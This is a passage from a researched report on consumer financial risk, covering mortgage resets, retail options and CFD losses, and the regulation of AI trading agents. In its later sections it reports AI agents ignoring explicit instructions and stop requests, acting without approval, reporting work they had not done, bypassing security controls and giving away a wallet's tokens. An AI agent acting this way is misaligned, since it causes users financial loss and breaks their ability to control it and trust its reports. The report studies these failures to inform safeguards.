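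Fuster and Willen compared loans whose payments fell at a reset after five years with similar loans that had not yet reset. Halving the payment reduced the monthly risk of falling seriously behind by about 55%. The effect of payments on default is usually hard to measure because the borrowers with the best credit refinance before their payments rise, which leaves the riskier ones behind. In this study, few borrowers had a reason to refinance, and most could not have done so because they owed more than their homes were worth. Fuster and Willen found little sign that borrowers responded before the reset, even though they could have predicted the lower payment. Either they did not anticipate it or they were too short of money for the prospect to help.

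This is strong evidence that a rule against variable rates would have hurt these borrowers by keeping their payments high. It also suggests that large increases are dangerous, although the study measured only reductions. Fuster and Willen conclude that fixed rates reduce the risk of default when house prices fall while interest rates rise, because borrowers with adjustable rates then face higher payments and cannot easily sell or refinance. They note that the United States as a whole had avoided that combination since at least the 1970s, though some regions had not. A borrower who judged adjustable loans by the national record would have seen decades of favourable evidence and very little about how the loans perform when they are most dangerous.

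## Retail options: approval checks and losses beyond the deposit

A lender can calculate the highest payment on an adjustable-rate mortgage before the borrower signs, but the possible loss on some options trades has no upper limit. Regulators therefore can't require brokers to disclose a maximum loss for those trades. They have instead tried screening the customers who want to make them and limiting what a customer can lose.

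### What a buyer and a seller can lose

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at the strike price. The seller of either option receives a payment, the premium, and must complete the trade if the buyer chooses to use that right. A standard US contract covers 100 shares.

Suppose a share trades at $48 and a customer pays $200 for a call option on 100 shares with a strike price of $50. If the share is below $50 when the option expires, she lets it lapse and loses the $200. If the share reaches $90, she can buy the shares for $5,000 and sell them for $9,000, a gain of $3,800 after the premium. At that price, a seller who doesn't own the shares, and so has sold an uncovered option, must buy them for $9,000 and hand them over for $5,000.

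| Share price at expiry | Buyer of the call | Seller of the uncovered call |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | loses $200 | gains $200 |
| $52 | breaks even | breaks even |
| $60 | gains $800 | loses $800 |
| $90 | gains $3,800 | loses $3,800 |
| $150 | gains $9,800 | loses $9,800 |

Both customers could truthfully say that they trade calls, and both would see a price of $200 when they placed the order. The buyer can lose at most that $200, but the seller, who can gain at most $200, has no limit on his loss because the share price can rise without limit.

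A seller who already owns the 100 shares does not face this danger, since he can hand them over. He gives up any gain above $50 and can still lose money if the shares fall. The loss from selling a put is limited because a share can't fall below zero. Someone who sells a $50 put for $200 can lose at most $4,800, which is 24 times what he received.

### Spreads, early assignment and margin calls

A trader can limit the loss on an option he sells by buying another one. In a bull put spread, he sells a put and buys a cheaper one with a lower strike price. If he sells a put with a $50 strike for $200 and buys one with a $45 strike for $80, he receives $120. If the share price collapses, he must buy 100 shares at $50 but can sell them at $45, so he loses $500 minus the $120, or $380.

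Before the spread expires, the account can look much worse than that. The holder of a US share option can usually exercise it at any time before it expires, so the seller of the $50 put may suddenly have to pay $5,000 for the shares, which is called early assignment. If he had little cash, his balance falls to nearly –$5,000. But he now owns the shares and still holds the $45 put, so he can sell them for at least $4,500. With 100 of these spreads, the account might show a cash balance of about –$490,000 even though the most he could lose was $38,000.

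The $380 limit can also fail. Suppose the share closes at $46 on a Friday, when both options expire. The holder of the $50 put makes him buy 100 shares at $50 each, while his own $45 put expires worthless. If bad news takes the share to $30 on Monday morning, he has lost $1,880, almost five times his supposed maximum. He could have prevented this by closing both positions on Friday afternoon, so the limit depended on someone monitoring them.

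To protect itself, a broker requires customers who sell uncovered options to keep margin, which is money or securities held in the account as collateral. Under the usual US formula, the seller of the $50 call needs about $960 in his account while the share is at $48, including the $200 premium. The requirement rises with the share price, and the broker may issue a margin call, a demand for more money. If the seller doesn't pay, the broker can buy back the option at the seller's expense.

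This works well when prices move gradually. If a takeover bid lifts the share from $48 to $90 overnight, buying back the option costs at least $4,000. That uses up the $960, and he owes the broker another $3,040. Margin makes an unpaid debt to the broker less likely, but it does not cap what the customer owes.

### Deciding who may trade

US brokers must decide whether options are suitable for a customer before letting her trade them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these brokers, sets out the procedure in Rule 2360. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15* (2021) reminded brokers that they must also keep reviewing options accounts after approving them. FINRA expects brokers to find out the essential facts about a customer's trading knowledge and experience, according to FMG Law's *FINRA's $3 Million Dollar Fine Against Webull*, which describes a penalty over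 Webull's options approvals.

Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Members' Obligations Concerning Options Accounts* explains that a broker should consider approving a customer only for certain trades, such as buying calls and puts, selling calls on shares she owns, or selling uncovered options. FINRA's *Rule 721. Opening of Accounts*, an older rule, required brokers to set a minimum account value for customers who sold uncovered options, record why they had approved each one, and give each a special written description of the risks. Rule 2360 contains similar conditions.

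This design is sensible because it separates the customer who can lose $200 from the one who can lose $3,800 or more. It also goes further than requiring a signature, since a broker can refuse someone who has read every warning and still wants to trade. Its weakness is that much of the evidence comes from the customer's own answers. She wants to be approved and may exaggerate her experience, and the broker earns money when she trades, so neither has much reason to make the check strict.

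### Robinhood's automated approvals and misleading balances

In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million, then the largest fine in the regulator's history, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in restitution. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

One finding was that Robinhood let programs it called "option account approval bots" decide who could trade options, with only limited oversight by senior staff. The bots often relied on inconsistent or illogical information, and Robinhood approved thousands of customers who either failed its own criteria or had warning signs in their accounts. The case shows how easily an approval check can become a formality when a brokerage is signing up millions of customers and wants to approve them quickly. Because Robinhood didn't apply its check properly, the case is little evidence of how well a properly applied one would protect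 people.

FINRA also found that the company had given millions of customers false or misleading information, including about how much cash they had, whether they could trade on margin and how much they could lose on certain options. Thousands of customers lost more than $7 million in total as a result.

Alex Kearns, a 20-year-old Robinhood customer, died by suicide in June 2020. His note expressed confusion about how he could have used margin when he believed he had not turned it on. A letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Underwood's office, cites news reports that his account displayed a cash balance of –$730,000 after a bull put spread. FINRA found that Robinhood had shown him an inaccurate negative balance. Even an accurate negative cash balance can differ from the customer's loss, because during the assignment of a spread it can leave out the value of the shares the customer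 has received and of the put that lets the customer sell them. The customer may therefore owe far less than the screen suggests, or nothing.

Robinhood said days later, in *Commitments to Improving our Options Offering* (2020), that it was considering stricter eligibility criteria and more education for customers who wanted to trade spreads. Better education would help with the vocabulary, but it would not have corrected a wrong number on the screen, and people frightened by a balance can't be expected to work out the correct one from the rules on assignment.

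Under Robinhood's *Brokerage Application Agreement*, a new account is a margin account by default, which allows types of options trades that a cash account doesn't, subject to approval. The online version warns that some complex strategies can lose more than the original investment. That is true, but a customer can't tell from the warning which trades it covers or whether she might lose an extra $50 or an extra $50,000.

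Customers who understood their positions could still be unable to act on them. Robinhood's website and app shut down on 2 and 3 March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile. The company had a continuity plan but didn't use it, because it covered only events at the company's physical premises. Some individual customers lost tens of thousands of dollars, and more than $5 million of the restitution was for outages.

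### How much individual traders lose

Most research on retail options measures everyday losses, which come mainly from buying options. In *Losing is Optional*, De Silva, So and Smith (2023) studied trades on two US exchanges that handled about a quarter of the market from January 2010 to February 2021. The exchanges label each order by type of trader, so the researchers could follow orders from non-professional customers, nearly all of whom were probably small investors.

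These customers bought heavily just before companies announced their earnings, when share prices often jump. They lost an average of 5% to 9% of the money they put into options around these announcements, and 10% to 14% when the market expected an especially large move. The total was about $3 billion. De Silva and colleagues identify three causes:

- The options were too expensive. To separate this from bad guesses about the direction of a share, the researchers looked at straddles, which combine a call and a put and pay off if the share moves far enough either way. Straddles returned 11% less at the announcements where traders expected the most volatility than at those where they expected the least.
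- Trading costs were high. A dealer sells an option for more than it will pay to buy the same option back. Half of that gap cost customers about 9% of their investment at the more volatile announcements.
- Customers sold too late. Straddles lost a further 9%, by the same comparison, over the following two weeks, while many customers held on.

Market makers, the dealers on the other side of the trades, gained the most. De Silva and colleagues note that Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2022) also found that market makers appear to profit substantially from trading against retail orders.

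The largest study of individual traders comes from India, where options trading has become widespread. In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, Patankar and Rath (2026) used records from 15 large brokers that cover about 90% of the country's individual traders in share options and futures. (A futures contract commits both sides to a trade at a set price on a set date.) Both work for the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of these traders lost money after costs. Together they lost about ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion), 92% of it on options.

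Earlier SEBI studies found much the same. About 93% of traders lost money over the three years to March 2024. Over the two years to March 2026, the results were:

| Net result over two years | Share of traders |
|---|---|
| Profit above ₹100,000 | 1.1% |
| Profit up to ₹100,000 | 7.9% |
| Loss up to ₹10,000 | 37.5% |
| Loss of ₹10,000 to ₹100,000 | 30.9% |
| Loss of ₹100,000 to ₹1 million | 19.0% |
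| Loss above ₹1 million | 3.6% |

Many of these losses were small, but people in the bottom row lost about ₹3 million each on average. Among traders whose declared income Patankar and Rath knew, about three-quarters declared less than ₹500,000 a year. The average loss in the latest year, ₹117,000, would take nearly a quarter of a ₹500,000 income.

#### What a high share of losers does and does not show

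The share of traders who lose, nearly nine in ten, is a poor measure of tail risk, because nearly 97% of the traders mainly bought options (TaxGuru, 2026, reproducing SEBI's press release). Buyers usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot, so most of them would lose even if the price were fair.

Suppose the share in the earlier example stays below $50 nine times out of ten and otherwise reaches $90. The buyer of the $200 call loses nine times out of ten but gains an average of $200 per trade, which the uncovered seller loses. Anyone who judged the two trades by how often they lose money would choose the seller's, which has the worse average result and the unlimited loss.

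The Indian figures show a milder version of this. In the latest year, 87% of people trading options on share indexes lost money, against 64% of those trading futures on individual shares. But the average futures trader lost more, at ₹141,790, than the average index options trader, at ₹95,305. The evidence that individuals are getting a bad deal is therefore the size of their combined loss, about a quarter of which went on transaction costs. These figures don't include how many people ended up owing their broker money.

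Robinhood argues that automation would let small investors compete with institutions, but profit data from India don't establish this. Firms using algorithms made 99% of the profits of professional trading firms and foreign investors there, but Patankar and Rath counted a firm as using algorithms if it placed even one algorithmic order during the year. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the algorithms earned the profits, or whether they would do so for someone with ₹50,000.

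#### Experience as an entry test

Approval systems often treat experience as a sign that a customer can handle risk, but the evidence for this is weak. TaxGuru reports that about 90% of Indian traders who kept trading after two straight years of losses lost money again the next year. A Brazilian study by Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, summarized by Patankar and Rath, followed people who began day trading index futures. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money.

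People who keep trading after two bad years may be unusually stubborn, so these results don't prove that nobody learns, but they suggest that "three years' experience" on an application form can mean three years of losses. The broker would probably learn more from a short quiz about a specific trade, including what it could cost if the share price doubled.

SEBI has recently concentrated on the products rather than the customers. From November 2024 it raised the minimum size of contracts, cut the number of contracts that expire each week and required sellers to post more margin on expiry day. The number of people trading options fell by about a quarter within six months, but those who stayed in index options traded 12% more on average. Daily spending on index options fell by 17%, but by early 2026 it was well above its earlier level. Patankar and Rath caution that they can't tell from their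 figures whether the rules caused any of this. If the rules did, they mainly kept out small traders, while the people at risk of the largest losses kept trading.

### The United States drops a wealth test

American regulators, by contrast, have loosened one eligibility rule. Customers who made four or more day trades in five business days, buying and selling the same security on margin within a day, used to need at least $25,000 in their accounts. WilmerHale's *SEC Approves Amendments to FINRA Rule 4210 Replacing Day Trading Margin Requirements* (2026) reports that on 14 April 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved ending this requirement. The change took effect on 4 June, according to FINRA (2026), and ACA Group's *FINRA Ends the Pattern Day Trader Rule* (2026) says that brokers have until 20 October 2027 to phase in the replacement.

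Brokers must now ensure that a margin account holds money in proportion to the customer's exposure throughout the day. Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026) explains that eligible accounts with more than $2,000 can day trade stocks and options on margin, within limits set by each broker.

The old test measured risk poorly because it counted trades. It could stop a customer with $20,000 from making four tiny trades, but it had no effect on someone with much less who sold a single uncovered call and held it for a month. Exposure is a better measure. However, the minimum did keep people with small accounts from trading constantly on margin, and the Indian figures give some reason to worry about them. Those with less than ₹100,000 in shares and funds but turnover above ₹10 million made up 13% of traders and suffered 52% of the losses. An AI agent of the kind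 Robinhood began admitting in May 2026 could make four day trades in a few minutes.

The change concerns margin, so brokers must still approve customers for options under Rule 2360. Closer monitoring also does not cap losses. The uncovered seller would still owe $3,040 if the share jumped to $90 overnight.

### Europe limits the loss as well as the access

In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) put several limits on contracts for difference, or CFDs. In a CFD, a customer and a firm agree that one will pay the other the change in an asset's price, and neither has to own the asset. The customer deposits only a fraction of the asset's value, so small price changes cause large gains or losses relative to the deposit. Patankar and Rath report ESMA's finding that between 74% and 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money, with average losses from €1,600 to €29,000.

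ESMA's decision, set out in its additional information on the measures, restricted leverage, the ratio of the position to the customer's own money. It also required firms to start closing a customer's positions once her account fell to half the minimum margin. For a customer with one position and only the minimum deposit, the two rules work out as follows:

| Asset | Maximum leverage | Price fall that triggers closure | Price fall that uses up the deposit |
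|---|---|---|---|
| Major currencies | 30:1 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Gold, major share indexes | 20:1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Other commodities | 10:1 | 5% | 10% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | 10% | 20% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | 25% | 50% |

Forced closure, like a margin call, fails if the price jumps. Suppose a customer deposits €1,000 and takes a €5,000 position in a company's shares, which open 30% lower the next morning. She has lost €1,500, which is €500 more than her deposit, and the firm had no chance to close the position at a better price.

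The EU rules deal with this through negative balance protection, which ESMA's notice defines as a limit on a retail client's total liability for the CFDs in an account to the funds in that account. The customer loses her €1,000 and the firm bears the other €500. This gives the firm a reason to avoid positions it can't close in time. The leverage limits reduce what the firm has to pay, because a share has to fall by more than 20% before the firm pays anything. But a customer who moves her life savings into the account can still lose all of them.

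Firms must also publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lost money over the past 12 months (Latham & Watkins, *First Use of ESMA Temporary Product Intervention Measures*, 2018). Like car star ratings, this single figure lets customers compare firms. It measures the share of accounts that lost money but not the size of the losses, so it would be a dangerous guide to uncovered options, where most sellers make money in a year without large price moves.

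ESMA renewed its temporary measures in autumn 2018, according to Dillon Eustace (2018). National regulators later made similar rules permanent. Australia adopted comparable limits in 2021, and Patankar and Rath report that 68% of retail CFD investors there lost money in the 2024 financial year, a total of more than A$458 million. Their figures for different countries aren't directly comparable, but a majority can clearly go on losing under these limits. Leverage limits and negative balance protection reduce the worst losses but have little effect on whether the bet is a good one.

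It is harder to establish whether the limits reduced harm overall, because they cover only retail clients and customers can leave that group. Under EU law, a customer who meets two of three tests (frequent trading, a portfolio above €500,000 or a year's relevant work in finance) can ask to be treated as a professional and trade with higher leverage. Customers can also open accounts with firms outside the EU. The most active traders have the strongest reasons to leave, and they may have the most to lose. A fall in recorded retail losses would therefore exaggerate the benefit unless someone also counted the losses of customers who had left.

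A leverage limit restricts experts fairly little, although people who value free choice can object that it treats every customer as a novice. An expert who wants a €5,000 position in a share can still take it by putting down €1,000 instead of, say, €250.

### A safeguard that did not work below zero

On 20 April 2020 the main US oil price fell below zero for the first time. Anyone holding a contract for May delivery would soon have to collect the oil, and storage was scarce, so traders were paying others to take their contracts. The contract settled at –$37.63 a barrel, according to an order by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Some smaller contracts that involved no physical oil used the same price, so customers holding those lost money too.

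A customer who bought one of these smaller 500-barrel contracts at $1 a barrel might have thought she could lose at most $500. At a price of –$37.63 a barrel, she lost $19,315.

Customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers couldn't see the negative price on their screens or enter an order to buy or sell below zero, as Bloomberg News' *Interactive Brokers Fined $1.75 Million for Lapses When Oil Fell* reports. The problem affected hundreds of accounts and led to losses of more than $80 million. The CFTC (2021) found that the company had not adequately prepared its system to receive negative prices or calculate margin from them. As a result, the monitoring meant to catch dangerous positions stopped working properly when the risk was greatest.

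Investment Executive's *CFTC settles with firm over losses caused by negative oil prices* says that Interactive Brokers knew oil prices could go negative and had taken some steps to prepare. Its trading system still did not allow for negative prices in practice. Software often contains such assumptions, for example that prices are positive or that there will always be a buyer, and years of normal operation do not expose them.

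The customers got their money back. The CFTC fined Interactive Brokers $1.75 million and ordered $82.57 million in restitution, but ThinkAdvisor's *Interactive Brokers Fined $1.75M for Failures Amid Oil Futures Price Collapse* (2021) notes that it credited the firm with the full restitution because the firm had already compensated them. It helped that the regulator could identify a fault and that the broker could afford to pay. A customer whose broker displayed every price correctly could have lost the same $19,315 and had no such claim.

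Negative balance protection, had it applied to these contracts, would not have depended on anyone foreseeing a negative price. Automatically closing positions limits losses only if the software detects the danger and can find a buyer. With negative balance protection, the firm promises not to collect more than the account holds, which covers the losses the software fails to prevent, as long as the firm has enough reserves to absorb them.

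## What users understand when they authorize an AI agent

The customers who lost money when oil prices went negative had chosen their own contracts. An AI agent can choose a contract for its user, who may then owe money on a commitment she neither selected nor saw. The earlier cases therefore cover only part of what she agrees to when she authorizes an agent.

### A goal instead of a formula

Someone who authorizes an AI agent usually gives it a goal in ordinary language. Griddy's customers and mortgage borrowers, by contrast, accepted a formula, and options traders accepted a particular contract at a stated price.

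| Arrangement | What the user accepts | Who chooses the later commitments | What the worst case depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griddy | The wholesale price | The household, by using power | The price cap and the household's use |
| Adjustable mortgage | An index plus a margin | Nobody | The lifetime cap |
| Uncovered call | One contract | The customer, trade by trade | The share price, which has no limit |
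| AI agent | A goal, perhaps with limits | The software | The products and money within its reach |

The comparison works well for open-ended exposure. Like a Griddy customer, the agent's user gives permission once, when nothing is wrong, and that permission covers amounts she hasn't seen. Losses can also build up quickly, as they can with electricity and options. Griddy's prices could change every five minutes, a takeover bid can ruin a seller of uncovered options overnight, and an agent may place several orders before its user next checks her phone. Mortgages are a poor comparison for speed because their payments usually rise over months or years.

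The comparison works less well for what the user could have calculated beforehand. A Griddy customer could have multiplied $9 by her daily use to find what a day at the cap would cost. A user who gives an agent a vague goal can't do a similar calculation. Suppose she puts $2,000 in an account and asks an agent to "earn some extra income without taking big risks". If the account permits both, the agent could buy 40 shares at $48 or sell the uncovered call from the earlier example. The call fits the request for "extra income" because it brings in $200 at once and makes money nine times out of ten. If the share then jumps to $90, buying the shares earns her $1,680, while selling the call leaves her owing her broker $1,800. Reading her agreement more carefully would not have told her which trade the agent would make.

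The AI agent has some advantages. It can check a price before it commits its user, and she can usually disconnect it quickly, whereas Griddy's customers needed another retailer to take them. But disconnecting it doesn't undo the trades it has already made. A clean record is also even weaker evidence than it was for the invented electricity plan, because a company may replace the model behind an agent several times in four years, and 48 good months could be the work of several models.

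The agent's discretion changes what the user agreed to, mainly because the size of her possible loss depends on choices the agent hasn't made yet. Unless something limits those choices, she has no worst case to understand.

### Permission that stops short of the last step

There is some evidence that people attach unspoken conditions to their instructions to an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The study used invented documents and a test email account. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it.

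After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from one to five. The average rating was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 objected to the agent sending the email without checking with them, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her approval. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

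A user can tell an agent to "send it" and still expect to see the draft first. An instruction to "invest this" may carry the same condition, since a trade, like an email, involves another party and can't simply be taken back. High stakes alone didn't make students want to be asked first. The task with the most at stake was identifying the final version of an assignment for submission, and it got the lowest rating for wanting to be asked, probably because the students would still hand in the work themselves.

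The 20 out of 20 result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had asked for the most confusing or risky part of the task, which encourages complaints, and their scenario required the students to get the email sent. The email task also had the lowest score for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Each student sent only one email, and someone who has approved fifty may feel differently about being asked for approval.

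### Failures that users expect to miss

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider range of problems in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had carried out its task in a way the user didn't expect. The 4,367 posts it found described 6,623 failures of 23 types. In about 15% of the failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% it ignored an explicit instruction, in 10% it reported work it hadn't done, and in 7.5% it acted outside the task. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail.

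The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate short descriptions of these failures. The types people considered most serious, including bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking, were generally also the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they judged written scenarios, so the study measured what they expected to notice, not what they would have caught. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who plans to supervise an agent by watching for trouble.

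People also had trouble remembering failures. Before reading the descriptions, only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific failure of this kind. Afterward, each type was familiar to at least one of them from experience. A user who says her agent has never failed may have forgotten the times it did.

Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to keep delegating than those who had only imagined it. Mittal and colleagues connect this with the gap Hertwig and Wulff reviewed between how people respond to risks they have read about and risks they have experienced. A simpler explanation may be that a study of frequent users leaves out anyone who suffered a serious loss and stopped using agents, so the failures in it will tend to be tolerable ones.

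### How approval becomes a habit

Asking the user before every transaction lets her choose each commitment herself only if she considers each request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from coding agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

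Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without considering them because there are so many. It can begin as a sensible way to save time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and each takes 20 seconds to read. The user spends about 13 minutes a day reading and sees a dangerous request roughly every 25 days, so she reads for about five and a half hours for each one she could stop. If that request would have cost her $50, she is earning $9 an hour and might as well stop reading, but at $5,000 she is earning $900 an hour and should continue. She doesn't know in advance how much a dangerous request would cost her, and the two situations look the same for the first few weeks.

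People probably overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a diligent user would also approve 93% if 93% of the requests were reasonable. Salerno and colleagues also describe a more revealing experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went too far. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Letting them write rules in advance did not help, as the rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to software. People set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide on those actions case by case.

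Clicking to approve an action is weak evidence that the user understood it. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. One developer with three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. A user who sees a price moving while her agent waits for an answer is under similar pressure.

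Among the practitioners, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. This extra care works if the danger is visible in the request. In the options example, the buyer and the uncovered seller would both see a price of $200, even though the seller could lose far more.

None of these samples resembles the customers of a trading app. The students and practitioners were all technically trained, and so were most of the 73 experienced users, 45% of whom were software engineers. The researchers did not put participants' own money at risk. Ordinary consumers probably know less about what an agent can do, which would make the findings too optimistic. They might also be more careful with their savings than a programmer is with a file he can restore from a backup, which would have the opposite effect. An experiment with real deposits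 would help settle which effect is larger.

### Finding out after the trade

A user who turns approvals off may still get a notice of each transaction. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) notes that Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade an agent makes. The notice is useful, but it comes too late for the user to give or refuse consent. If the agent buys 100 shares at $50 and she reads the notice when they are worth $46, selling them means a $400 loss that she could have avoided by refusing the trade beforehand.

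The company can reasonably reply that she consented when she turned approvals off, and that the notice is only a record. If so, the notice can't make up for anything she failed to understand at the time, though it does let her stop the next trade. If she reads the notice and keeps the shares for a month, her silence arguably means she has accepted the trade, whereas someone who was asleep when the price fell has not.

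A brokerage's notice at least comes from the firm that carried out the trade. Many users also rely on the agent's own account of its work, and then they know only what that account includes. In one of the Reddit posts, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that one of them had not changed.

An omission can be as misleading as a false statement. In another task from Pochampally and colleagues, the agent planned a two-day schedule and also saved a file that nobody had asked for. Eight of the 20 students expressed surprise at the file, and one complained that the agent had not mentioned it. The researchers suggest a real-time log of the files an agent touches, so that users would not have to depend on its summary.

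The extra file did no harm, but a similar omission by a trading agent could be expensive. Suppose a user tells her agent to sell her shares if they fall below $40, and the agent loses its source of prices. If its daily summary doesn't mention this, she will believe she is still protected. The brokerage's notices won't alert her, because they report trades and none took place.

### The agent that gave away its tokens

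Finder illustrates the danger with Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent that was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in February 2026 but sent about $250,000 in cryptocurrency. Its developer, Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, described the incident in a Substack post, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

He had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, access to trading systems and its own account on X, and told it to do whatever it wanted. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he had also told it to make no mistakes, and said he had focused more on its personality and motivations than on guardrails.

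Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and giving them to people who begged for money online. Its session later crashed because the name of a software tool was too long, and its developer had to start a new session. The agent read its old messages and resumed the giveaways, but the new session had no record of the tokens the agent already owned. It bought about $300 worth for a man who had asked for help with his uncle's medical treatment. When it checked the balance after the purchase, it treated all 52 million tokens as the ones it had just bought and sent them all to him.

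Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* describes the mistake differently. In its account, the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent exactly a thousand times as many, which sounds more like a misplaced decimal point. SolanaFloor adds that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The public transaction record confirms the transfer but doesn't show why it happened.

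Estimates of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000, but these are paper values, and nobody could have sold that many tokens at once for close to that much. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of SolanaFloor's $441,000 valuation, though selling more slowly might have brought in more. The developer had not paid for the tokens, and the publicity brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

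This was hardly a typical consumer loss, but it shows that a deposit can be a poor guide to how much an agent can lose. The developer deposited $50,000, but the agent gave away something with a far higher market value because other people had added to the wallet. He also understood the technology much better than most customers would, and wrote that he knew about all the weaknesses involved and still overlooked one.

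Instructions can disappear in a similar way. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user who asked her agent to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. It kept clearing emails after she had told it several times to stop. The incident involved no money, but a user who limits an agent's spending only by telling it to be careful relies on the same kind of memory. After a failure, the 73 experienced users also proposed instructions more often than any other remedy.

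One strange case can't show how often agents lose their users' money. Even a shortage of documented cases would be weak evidence that losses are rare, because large brokerages only began offering these agents in 2026 and a mistaken trade can look like bad luck. Reports of harm are clearer for AI advice, where the person still makes the decision. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says consumer advisers had seen multiple cases, including people who made poor financial decisions because of inaccurate or incomplete AI answers.

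### What consumers would delegate, and who they think would help

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* gives a better idea of how ordinary people feel. The polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers in April 2026 and showed each of them three versions of a financial service, with the software doing more each time. The shares who said they would definitely or probably use it were:

| What the AI does | All consumers | People who had used AI |
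|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and the customer acts | 36% | 48% |
| Acts, with permission each time | 30% | 40% |
| Acts alone, within instructions set in advance | 20% | 28% |

The share of people willing to let the AI act alone ranged from 16% for moving money between accounts to 24% for managing insurance. It fell from 30% among people aged 25 to 34 to 7% among those over 75. It was 28% among people the survey classed as financially vulnerable, so some of the people least able to afford a large mistake were among the most willing.

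These answers concern imaginary products, and the descriptions were fairly reassuring. In the version for moving money, the AI would follow the customer's rules for bills and savings and tell her what it had done, but the description did not mention what an error might cost. People were more cautious in practice, with only about 2% of those surveyed saying they had given an AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software for a personal finance task, although few such services existed at the time.

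More survey respondents thought the version of the AI that acts alone would increase the chance of a mistake than thought it would reduce it. Two-thirds were very concerned that AI in financial services would leave them unprotected if something went wrong. Yet many did not know that they would have no formal route to redress if they got investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT and something went wrong.

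| Group | Correct | Believed they could complain formally | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| People who had used AI | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| People who used AI for personal finance | 39% | 41% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances were no more likely than others to know the answer, but they were twice as likely to believe in a protection that didn't exist. They may have learned to trust these tools without learning about the rules, or people who assume they are protected may be more willing to try them. Many participants in eight focus groups Mills describes also assumed safeguards were already in place.

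The question was about advice, so it doesn't show what people believe about an agent that trades for them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* explains that the regulator doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools but would probably cover one built specifically to give financial advice. A consumer would have to know which kind she was using to know whether it was covered. If she wrongly expects an ombudsman to get her money back, she can underestimate how much of a loss she would bear, even if she knows exactly how much the agent might lose.

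## Limits, defaults and disclosures that bound an AI agent

A user can know the most an agent might lose only if that loss is capped before the agent starts. Companies offer several controls that seem to cap losses, but most restrict only something narrower, such as the size of one order or the period in which the agent can place orders, and don't limit the total loss.

### What each control caps

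| Control | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account | The money the agent can spend | Debts beyond the balance, if the account can borrow or sell options |
| Limit per transaction | The size of one charge or order | The number of orders, and later charges under the same contract |
| Cumulative limit | The total charged in a period | Contracts that outlast the period |
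| List of permitted products | The kinds of loss that can occur | The amount the agent puts into each product |
| Approvals | Transactions the user rejects | Transactions she approves without understanding them |
| Expiry date | The time in which the agent can make new commitments | Commitments it has already made |
| Delay | How soon a transaction becomes final | Mistakes she doesn't notice in time |
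| Disconnection | New orders | Submitted orders, open positions and signed contracts |

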